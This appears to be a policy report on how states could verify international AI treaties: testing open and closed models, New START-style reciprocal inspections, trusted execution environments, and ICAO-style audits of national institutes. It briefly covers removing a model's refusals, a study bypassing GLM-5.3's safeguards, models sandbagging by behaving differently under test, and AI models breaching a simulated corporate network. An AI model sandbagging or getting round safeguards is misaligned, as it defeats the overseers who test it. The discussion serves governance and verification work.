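Open weights also make disagreements easier to settle. Two states can compare fingerprints of their files to confirm that they have the same model, then run each other's tests. They still need to agree on settings, as the Japanese case shows, and on the exact version. For example, CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers, and checked that compression hadn't noticeably weakened the model.

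A tester with the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals, as an attacker could. CAISI chose not to do this with GLM-5.2. This probably made little difference to the model's hacking score, since it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. But GLM-5.2 did refuse some sensitive biology questions, so testing it with refusals in place could miss an ability that a determined user could access by removing them.

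A foreign government gets an open-weight model's weights only when everyone else does, and the copies can't be recalled if later tests find a problem. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. By then the weights had been public for about a month. To keep a model like this from spreading, a treaty body would have to decide before release, when outsiders can't yet download the weights. The British and American institutes had to test Kimi K3 in that period, and they could run only some of their tests.

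Outside governments can't fully test a closed model even after its release. They can buy access to the public version, if the developer sells it in their country, but they can't check which version they are using or switch off the filters. The British and American institutes could test American models without their filters because the developers cooperated, and a rival state would need an agreement to get similar cooperation. If a treaty relied on unilateral tests, developers could mostly avoid foreign scrutiny by keeping their weights private, and a state could shield its strongest models by telling its companies not to publish them.

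## Rival states testing each other's models by agreement

A treaty could solve this problem by letting each party test the other's closed models in return for accepting tests of its own. The United States and Russia had a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons under New START, which was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. Its inspectors counted physical objects, which is easier than measuring what an AI model can do. But the two hostile governments did open secret military bases to each other, and the US State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides.

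### How New START worked

New START limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Each country declared its own weapons in a shared database that listed their numbers, types and locations. The two sides updated it every six months and notified each other of changes in between.

Article XI and the treaty's protocol let each side check these declarations with up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites, such as storage depots, that had only non-deployed ones. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before entering the country and named the site only after they arrived. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads first, which let the inspectors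 count them without seeing their design.

Each side also had to exhibit new types of weapon so that the other could record their distinguishing features. In November 2019 Russia showed American inspectors Avangard, a new glide vehicle that carries a warhead at very high speed. Russia accepted that the treaty covered Avangard, but said it did not cover two other new weapons, a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

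Article V of New START let a party raise a "new kind" of weapon in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides normally met twice a year. The commission could act only if both sides agreed, and neither could take a dispute to a court or an outside expert. The United States stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers under the treaty, and from 2018 Russia complained that it couldn't confirm they were permanently unable to launch nuclear weapons. This was close to a dispute over what the treaty covered, and it was still unresolved when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

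The two sides paused inspections in spring 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, inspections had taken place in only about nine of its fifteen years.

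### Testing a model without getting a copy

Suppose China doubts the NSA's finding on Alder, the hypothetical American model, and the treaty lets Chinese testers check it. The American developer won't give them the weights, and they won't give the NSA their test tasks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify three difficulties with such a test: making sure the testers get the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the test effective.

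The developer starts by publishing a hash of Alder, a number that serves as the model's fingerprint. The standard method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number with 256 binary digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody can work backwards from the number to the weights. To cheat, the developer would need two models with the same hash, a weak one for the test and a strong one for its customers. Finding any two files with the same hash by trial and error takes about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, attempts, which would take a computer making 10^21 attempts a second about 11 billion years.

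Short notice under New START gave the host little time to move missiles before an inspection, but a developer can replace a file in minutes, so even 32 hours' notice would be far too long. Fingerprints can prevent substitution instead, if the developer has to publish them for all its models before it knows which one China will choose. The fingerprint should also cover the software around the model, because GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on whether that software preserved its earlier reasoning.

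The test would then run on a machine that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running. Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature under the name Confidential Computing. The developer would load Alder, and the Chinese testers their tasks, in encrypted form. The machine would check that Alder matched its published fingerprint and run only code that both sides had approved.

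Only the results that both sides had agreed on in advance would leave the machine. If they agreed to release the number of successes in 30 attempts, each test would have 31 possible results, or about five bits of information. A model with 200 billion 16-bit weights takes up 3.2 × 10^12 bits, so even if the Chinese testers had hidden a way to smuggle out the weights in the scores, they would need hundreds of billions of tests. Limiting the output serves the same purpose as covering the warheads.

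Finally, China needs to know that the Alder it tested is the Alder that the developer and its customers use. If the developer also ran the model in trusted execution environments, the chips could report the fingerprint during normal work. Another method is to take a random sample of the answers that the model has given in use, rerun the same questions on the trusted machine and compare the results. If a stronger model had secretly produced 1% of the answers, the chance that a sample of n answers would include at least one of them is

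1 − 0.99^n

which passes 95% at about 300 answers. The comparison isn't simple, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips as small rounding differences build up. The developer could also leave the suspicious answers out of its records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what a state has declared from looking for what it hasn't. Even a perfect test of Alder would not reveal a stronger model in an undeclared data centre. To find that model, inspectors would need to account for the country's AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips through the supply chain is more promising than searching for secret data centres.

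A matching fingerprint doesn't rule out sandbagging either, because the same file can behave differently in a test and in normal use. China could reduce this risk by asking to retrain Alder briefly on practice tasks inside the trusted machine, with the retrained copy deleted afterwards. China could also disguise some test tasks as ordinary customers' work.

### What each side could still learn

The less information leaves the machine, the harder it is to test the model well. Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, needed logs to learn why its first score for GLM-5.3 was so low. Testers who saw only "0 successes in 30 attempts" could not tell whether Alder was weak or their software was broken. They would also struggle with elicitation, since they improve prompts and tools by watching where a model goes wrong.

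Giving Chinese testers full transcripts would solve this, but another developer could train its own model on them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models in this way and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe it would be unlikely to give a Chinese government institute millions of words of a closed model's reasoning.

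As a compromise, the machine could also release a few simple counts, such as how often the model submitted an answer or ran out of time. It could run the same tasks on an open-weight model whose score on them is well known, to show whether the software worked. A few Chinese testers could read transcripts on a screen in a supervised room where they couldn't copy them. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility that an AI system trusted by both sides could conduct the test, reading everything inside the machine and reporting only its conclusion. But each government would suspect a system that the other had built, and an open-weight system that both had examined might be too weak to judge the best closed models.

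The American side could also learn what tasks the Chinese tests contain, and the developer could then train its next model to fail them. The NSA could learn from the tasks which attacks Chinese experts consider possible, and perhaps which software flaws they know about. Requiring both sides to approve the code makes the tasks harder to keep secret, because the Americans have to read a program to be sure that it won't leak the weights.

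One answer is to let both sides read the program that runs the test and controls what leaves the machine, while the tasks stay encrypted. The Americans would then accept files they couldn't read, but the program would limit any damage. After the test, both sides could watch the machine's storage drives being destroyed. The Chinese testers should still leave out any software flaw they wanted to keep secret, even though this would make the test easier.

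The visitors also learn something about the model itself from its score. If China learns that Alder succeeds in 3 of 30 attempts, it knows more about a tool the American armed forces may be using. Releasing only "covered" or "not covered" would reveal less but hide how close the result was. A reasonable rule would be to release the full score only when it is near the threshold.

### Which parts exist

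Some of this technology is in everyday use, but other parts exist only as designs. The table combines the state of development described by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues with the needs of a test like Alder's:

| Part of the procedure | Available now | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the model | Standard software | An agreed list of the files to include |
| Trusted execution on AI chips | Commercial chips with Confidential Computing | Protection against a state that has the machine in its hands |
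| A machine both states trust | Ordinary small clusters of AI chips | A cluster that both states have physically secured |
| Checks on the model in use | Rerunning samples of its work | Reliable comparison between machines, and protection against falsified records |
| Monitoring of data passing between chips | Possibly some existing devices | An approved device, and software to confirm that the chips ran only the declared work |
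| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |

Chip security is the most serious gap. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that basic versions of these techniques would soon be available, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD processors. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted the secret keys that the processors use to prove what they are running, and showed that the attack could also undermine Nvidia's protection. The attack requires physical access to the server. The country hosting the test machine would have that access unless the other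 side also guarded the machine.

China would also have to trust chips designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust chips designed by a Chinese one. The two sides could buy a batch of identical machines, let each side choose some at random to take apart, and use one of those left over. This would make tampering riskier, but it would not reveal a flaw in every chip if inspectors didn't know how to find it.

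Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance, three technical and three based on people. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, although their value would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were. These methods would be well suited to catching a developer that submitted a weakened model, because several engineers would probably have had to prepare it.

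States could start without the full technical system if they were willing to give more access. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Chinese testers might travel to an American data centre and run tests on the developer's own computers, under supervision. They would have to use tasks they didn't mind revealing, and they would be less sure that they had tested the right model. They could still learn more from this limited test than from an NSA statement alone.

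### Believing one's own inspectors

The main argument for reciprocal testing is that a government trusts its own experts more than its rival's. In the earlier calculation, a party that doubted the NSA's honesty still put the chance that Alder was above the threshold at about 27% after the NSA cleared it. If Chinese testers ran an equally good test themselves and got the same result, China's estimate would fall to about 7%.

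This works only if China is confident that it has tested the real Alder. If it thinks there is an even chance that the Americans supplied a model prepared to fail, the same calculation as before brings the estimate back to 27%. Proving the model's identity therefore matters as much as the nationality of the testers.

Reciprocity also gives each side a reason to keep its requests reasonable. A government that demanded full transcripts or made dozens of groundless requests could expect the same treatment. New START's equal quotas worked this way. An AI treaty could let each side choose a few models to test each year. If a country declared that 20 closed models fell outside the treaty and its rival tested five of them at random, any particular model that had been wrongly excluded would have a 25% chance of being tested. The rival could probably do better by choosing the models with the strongest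 public results.

With only two parties, nobody can break the tie when their tests disagree. A state gains if its rival's best model is covered and its own is not, so its testers have a reason to interpret close results against the rival. The United States would therefore have little reason to believe China's finding that Alder was covered. The dispute over American launch tubes and bombers under New START lasted for years even though the equipment could be inspected, and a disputed AI test would involve more judgement.

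Reciprocity makes the arrangement acceptable, but it can also destroy it. Once Russia stopped cooperating, the United States withheld its own information in return. This was a reasonable way to put pressure on Russia, but it left both sides knowing less. An AI agreement would face similar pressure from unrelated disputes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in November 2026, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. A government angry about such a measure could cancel the next test. Treating a model as covered until it is tested would make cancellation less attractive to its home state.

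At present, China would also gain more new access from a reciprocal agreement than the United States would. The United States can already test many of the best Chinese models without permission because their weights are public, while the best American models are closed. The United States might still want an agreement in case Chinese companies start keeping their weights private, or to examine models that the Chinese government had never released. But American negotiators would probably ask for something else in return.

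New START's inspectors visited government property, but private companies own most of the leading AI models. Each government would need the legal power to make its companies accept foreign testers. The American framework is voluntary for developers, so the United States would probably have to pass a law before it could promise China a test of Alder.

Countries with neither leading models nor skilled testers would have no place in the exchange, because they have no model to offer in return for access and many couldn't run a demanding test if they got it. A model that the tests missed could still attack their networks. The two main powers might even find it convenient to leave each other's military models alone, and nobody outside the arrangement could object. Publishing the results would help, but other countries would still have to trust two governments that both have an interest in keeping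 their own models free of restrictions.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started official talks on AI, but they have not agreed to test each other's models. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed a dialogue but did not formally establish one, Lim and Kok report. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade negotiations makes the talks easy to arrange, because the same officials already meet, but it also exposes them to disputes over tariffs and chips.

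At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The governments planned another session for November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

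The channel requires much less trust than testing. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that both sides need only recognise their shared vulnerabilities. But earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Before the November session, the two sides described its agenda differently. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics: common standards for classifying risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a greater role for China and other countries in AI governance. It did not mention testing. Common risk standards would still matter for deciding which models a treaty covers, because the two countries would need to agree on what counts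 as a serious risk before they could agree on a threshold.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The agenda, as the American side describes it, therefore includes testing only as an exchange of methods. Bessent did not propose giving either country access to the other's models.

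Neither government appears to have published a result from the November session by early December, or confirmed that it took place separately from the leaders' summit. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions testing. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next session as scheduled for that month. It proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

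Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they want to do more than exchange documents, they could have their testing institutes run the same hacking test on the same open-weight model and compare scores and logs. Neither side would have to reveal a closed model or a secret task, and both would learn how far their results differ before a legal decision depended on those results.

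## National institutes working under international rules

Reciprocal testing suits two governments that both have strong models and skilled testers. A treaty with more members could leave each state to test its own developers' models, with international checks on how well it does so. Chinese testers would then not need access to Alder, the American model, but China would have to trust the American institute that tested it and whoever checked that institute.

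### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty that would let developers train powerful models only while government institutes were satisfied that the risks were acceptable. It would work in four steps:

1. The national institutes set a computation threshold, decide how to count towards it and revise it as training methods improve. They can add other measures.
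2. A developer whose model is above the threshold submits to audits during training, at intervals that the institutes approve. Institutes or other public bodies test the model with white-box access or something close to it, while accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and management.
3. The developer has to convince the institutes that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.
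4. If it fails, its home state has to make it pause development.

Deciding whether the treaty covers a model is fairly simple here, because it depends mainly on a count of operations. Later tests of what the model can do determine whether development continues. A state that wanted to protect its developer would therefore have less reason to dispute coverage and more reason to call the risk acceptable.

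The level of the threshold would still be contentious. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Larch, the hypothetical model just under the European threshold, would exceed most of the proposed ones.

The treaty would ideally apply to military and civilian models, and would need both the United States and China as members. It gives the network of institutes authority to pause development but leaves enforcement to the states, and it has no voting rule for disagreements between institutes. Suppose the American institute considers Alder's risk acceptable and the Chinese institute doesn't. The network adds little to a national decision if the American institute's view prevails, but if a majority can overrule it, foreign governments can stop an American company's work.

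Most members of a majority would also be voting on a model they had not examined. Security rules may prevent an institute from testing foreign models in depth, so Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results. Britain and Japan could probably accept American results. China would again have to rely on an American finding, though it would at least have helped to set the threshold.

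### Certifying the state instead of the model

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models, and leave testing to others. To get a certificate, a country would have to adopt minimum standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them.

In their version, national regulators would license any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The American regulator would decide whether Alder needed a licence, and the organisation would judge whether the American system worked.

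Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell it AI chips. A stricter version makes these restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. This would make punishment the default, whereas normally a government has to find the political will to punish another. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a major market left, others might follow and the stricter version could collapse.

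Supporters of testing by national institutes give secrecy as their main reason. International inspectors who examined the most advanced developers would probably learn how to build similar models. A national regulator can keep most of that knowledge inside the country.

Some secrets still affect the international rules. If an American company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10^24 operations would be ten times too high, and only the company and its government might know. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a new standard without giving the technical explanation, though they accept that this would be less persuasive. Rival states might well suspect that the real purpose was to burden their developers.

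The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. This makes agreement easier, but a government could exempt a dangerous model by moving the project into its defence ministry.

### What aviation auditors check

The certification plan borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency created under the Chicago Convention of 1944. The convention leaves aircraft certification to states rather than ICAO. Article 31 requires an aircraft flying internationally to carry a certificate of airworthiness from the country where it is registered. Under Article 33, other countries must recognise the certificate if the registering country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

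The arrangement is also practical, because certifying a new airliner takes years of work with the manufacturer's engineers, and the countries that build airliners already have authorities with the staff to do it. Those authorities can also ground an aircraft or withdraw a licence, which ICAO has no power to do.

ICAO's auditors examine eight parts of a state's safety system. Five are things the state should have in place: aviation laws, detailed regulations, a responsible authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three are whether the state licenses people and companies properly, keeps inspecting them and fixes the problems it finds. An AI treaty could adopt this list almost unchanged. Auditors would check whether a state's institute had a legal right to a developer's weights, enough engineers and a written test procedure, and whether it had followed that procedure when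 deciding which models the treaty covered.

If auditors find that a state can't properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, ICAO can issue a "significant safety concern". Other states decide how to respond, since the warning doesn't itself ban anyone from flying. In 2015 ICAO issued such a warning after finding that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. The American regulator, the FAA, runs its own assessments of foreign authorities. It downgraded Thailand that December, so Thai airlines could not start new services to the United States. Thailand set up a new authority and rechecked its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

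A state that fails an audit can also get help. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and institutions in France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. ICAO eventually closed its safety concern, but the EU kept the ban it had imposed on all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006.

Trager and colleagues cite a fall in accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, navigation and pilot training explain much of the improvement, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

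Such an audit can miss a bad decision in an individual case. The FAA had the laws, engineers and procedures that ICAO looks for, but it still certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a dangerous flaw. The American AI system could likewise get high marks in an audit in the same year that it wrongly cleared Alder. Two crashes made it clear that something was wrong with the 737 MAX, but a wrongly cleared model might cause no visible harm for years, so auditors under an AI treaty would need to reopen individual cases.

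Anti-money-laundering rules offer a partial improvement. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets those rules, assesses states against 11 practical outcomes as well as reading their laws. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but it is hard to say how much money laundering fell, because nobody can measure it well.

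### Which states have institutes

Ten other countries have set up bodies like the UK's AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Their size and legal powers differ widely. The figures below come from different years and give only a rough idea of scale:

| Body | Staff or money | Power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | None |
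| EU AI Office | 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 on AI safety | Yes, under the AI Act |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | None at its founding |

The British staff and annual budget figures come from UK AISI, and the figure for extra money comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The British institute has more money than the American and Canadian ones had in those years, but a developer can refuse to give it a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps, including statutory powers for model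 access and the "power to stop". Britain would have to fill both of these gaps before it could carry out its part of the conditional treaty.

The EU's AI Office can demand a model's weights but has few people to examine them. In the United States, the capacity is split between two agencies. The NSA has skilled hackers and a leading role in deciding which models are covered, while CAISI has published the tests that other governments can read. If the NSA made the decisions, it might refuse to show its files to an international auditor.

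China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, but other researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. In February 2025, a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. A treaty would have to name the body whose findings counted as China's. Most other countries have no testing institute.

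### Zero Energy and the misconfigured router

The British institute's latest hacking test shows how skilled a national tester can be. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The test comes close to the hypothetical treaty's threshold for hacking ability.

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It worked with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models started on a computer outside the company's Windows systems, with no password for those systems, and had to obtain an administrator's credentials for the research department.

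Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models planned experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking ability.

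But the institute had misconfigured a router, according to its technical report, which Zorz (2026) quotes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The error let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach the protected servers directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

If a coverage decision depended on this test, OpenAI could fairly argue that its models had skipped the first line of defence. It could add that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and that the institute had switched off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. But the remaining defences were still hard to beat, and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past them. The result is strong evidence that the newer models are much better at hacking, but weaker evidence that they meet a definition requiring a well-defended network, because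 nobody knows how they would have done with the router set up correctly.

Japan's institute made an error that lowered a model's score, and the British institute's error probably made it easier for a model to succeed. Both institutes disclosed their errors. Even competent institutes like these make mistakes, so international rules should require institutes to repeat flawed tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so the British institute could repair the router and repeat the runs within days if it ran several at once. The model could stay provisionally covered by the treaty in the meantime.

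Running the test is cheap compared with building it. At the median cost of $168, 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra come to about

12 × $168 ≈ $2,000

A small country could pay for that, but it would struggle to spend five months building a network with expert help. If the British institute shared its network confidentially, other institutes could check one another's results without building their own networks.

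An institute that spent too little on testing would still get the wrong answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a tester that stopped each run at $100 would have recorded at least six failures in 12 attempts, even though the model succeeded every time with more money. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported in July that the institute had cautioned policymakers about this problem. International rules should set a minimum budget for each run. Otherwise, poorer institutes will exempt models that richer ones would place under the treaty.

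The test may also soon become outdated. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his team had expected the network to resist attack for much longer. A treaty that named one test would need a replacement ready. It would also need a rule on the order of testing, because the institute has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other developers' models later. If the results triggered duties, OpenAI would bear them before an equally capable competitor whose models had not yet been tested.

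### Joint tests by the institutes' network

The institutes already have an international network, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers led work on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. Later exercises, up to July 2025, covered more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software. The members tested the agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They mainly wanted to learn how to test consistently, not to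 rank the models or clear them for release.

The British and American institutes went further on their own in late 2024 by testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Scholefield and colleagues take these tests as proof that public bodies can audit closed models and share what they find, though the tests show this only for two close allies working with willing developers. Neither institute could have forced either company to take part or stopped a release.

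The network appears to have no power to make decisions about models. It can't demand access, declare with legal effect that a model is dangerous or overrule a member's finding, and its members have not promised to accept one another's results. Under the conditional treaty, it would need a new legal basis, a voting rule and Chinese participation. The joint exercises would be useful preparation, because institutes that use different settings will disagree even when all are honest.

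### States that cannot test

A country can host an important developer without having anyone able to test the developer's model. It may have cheap electricity and large data centres but only a handful of officials who understand AI. Under either proposal, such a country would be responsible for deciding whether the treaty covers the model, which it couldn't do well. It would probably adopt the developer's own finding as its official decision.

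Developers might even seek out such countries. Shipowners have long registered vessels in states with light rules, even when they live elsewhere. Governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports and detaining unsafe ones. Trager and colleagues note that ships can face costly delays or lose access to ports when states fall short of international maritime standards. An AI treaty could similarly require extra checks on models from states with a poor testing record.

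Trager and colleagues would also let the international organisation monitor companies for states that asked for it. Its experts would do the technical work, and the home state would impose any penalties. This would cost a small country less than building its own institute, and other states might trust the result more. On trust, they quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said people would have less confidence in a lift that only the building's owner had inspected.

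Scholefield and colleagues discuss another remedy, in which several countries share a regional institute. Five neighbours that could each afford ten testers could together employ fifty, enough for separate hacking and biology teams. They would have to agree in advance whose models to test first and where to keep the weights. A country could also borrow testers from an established institute for a single case, much as Kyrgyzstan borrowed aviation experts. Borrowing is quicker, but the developer might reasonably fear that a British or American tester would take its secrets home.

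### States that protect their own developers

Extra staff won't help a national institute if its government doesn't want an accurate result. The government might see its leading developer as a national champion and want to exempt it from the treaty's duties. The institute could work under excellent laws, employ excellent engineers and pass every audit, yet still test that developer's model with a small budget and poor tools.

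Laboratories in other fields check one another by measuring identical samples, and AI institutes could do the same with open-weight models. An institute might pass if its result fell within ten percentage points of an agreed reference. With CAISI's 61% for GLM-5.3 as the reference, the Japanese institute's first result of 3.8% would have failed and its corrected result of 52.1% would have passed. This check would identify an institute that couldn't test well, but not one that tested the shared model carefully and its national champion's model carelessly.

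To catch that, outsiders have to examine the champion's case itself. Auditors could choose a few of each state's decisions near the threshold, read the complete logs, and compare the effort with what the institute put into testing the shared model. A treaty could also have one or two testers from other states attend such a test, where they could watch for weak effort without taking a copy of the weights. The home state would probably refuse a tester from its main rival, but one from a third country that both sides accepted would be easier to admit.

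The treaty should also protect an objecting state's right to run its own test where it can get access. By contrast, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs certification schemes for electrical products, forbids countries from repeating one another's tests, so that they can't use extra testing as a trade barrier. That rule makes sense for products such as kettles, where a mistake affects a few customers. Failing to identify an AI model that the treaty covers could harm every party, so the cost of a second test would be small in comparison.

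Trade restrictions would be a weak threat against the states most likely to protect a national champion. Many countries depend on American models and chips, so cutting off the United States over one disputed finding would hurt their own companies. China would suffer less than a small country from losing foreign markets, and it already faces American controls on advanced chips. Withdrawing a country's certificate would also punish all its developers for a decision about one model. A better first response would be to stop recognising the institute's finding on that model and treat the model as covered, while leaving the country's other certificates in place.

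## A dedicated international testing body

A rival may not believe a home state's institute when it clears a model, and the home state may not believe the rival's testers either. A treaty could create an international body with its own testers and no models of its own to protect. In the Alder example, China still saw a 27% chance that the model was above the threshold because it doubted the NSA's honesty. If China saw only a one-in-ten chance that an international body would clear the model whatever the test showed, the same calculation would give about 12%. The body could also test models for the many countries without testers.

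No such body exists for AI. The evidence on how one would work comes from draft treaties and from nuclear inspections.

### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. It has produced two draft treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanied a book published in September 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a revised version that November.

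The September draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on a United Nations body. All parties would meet in a conference, with one vote each. A 15-member council would oversee the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the conference would elect ten other countries. The council would decide most questions by simple majority, without vetoes, so the ten elected members could outvote the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France combined. Ten members would make a quorum, so as few as six votes could change a threshold.

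In the November draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to any new decision, and either can veto decisions by the treaty's Coalition Technical Body. Other countries can join the treaty, but they get a vote only if the council admits them. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

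| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes thresholds | A council majority; in an emergency, the director-general alone for 30 days | The United States and China together; in an emergency, the director-general alone for 30 days |
| Who approves a monitored training run | The agency; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time | An American and a Chinese inspector at the site, both in writing |
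| Who tests models | Agency officials | Officials of the technical body |
| Who sees details of declared training runs | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who sees test results | Parties may get a summary | Parties may get a summary; the United States and China also get all information relevant to compliance |
| Who approves a short-notice inspection of a suspected site | A council majority | The United States and China together |
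| Who pays | All parties | The council's members |

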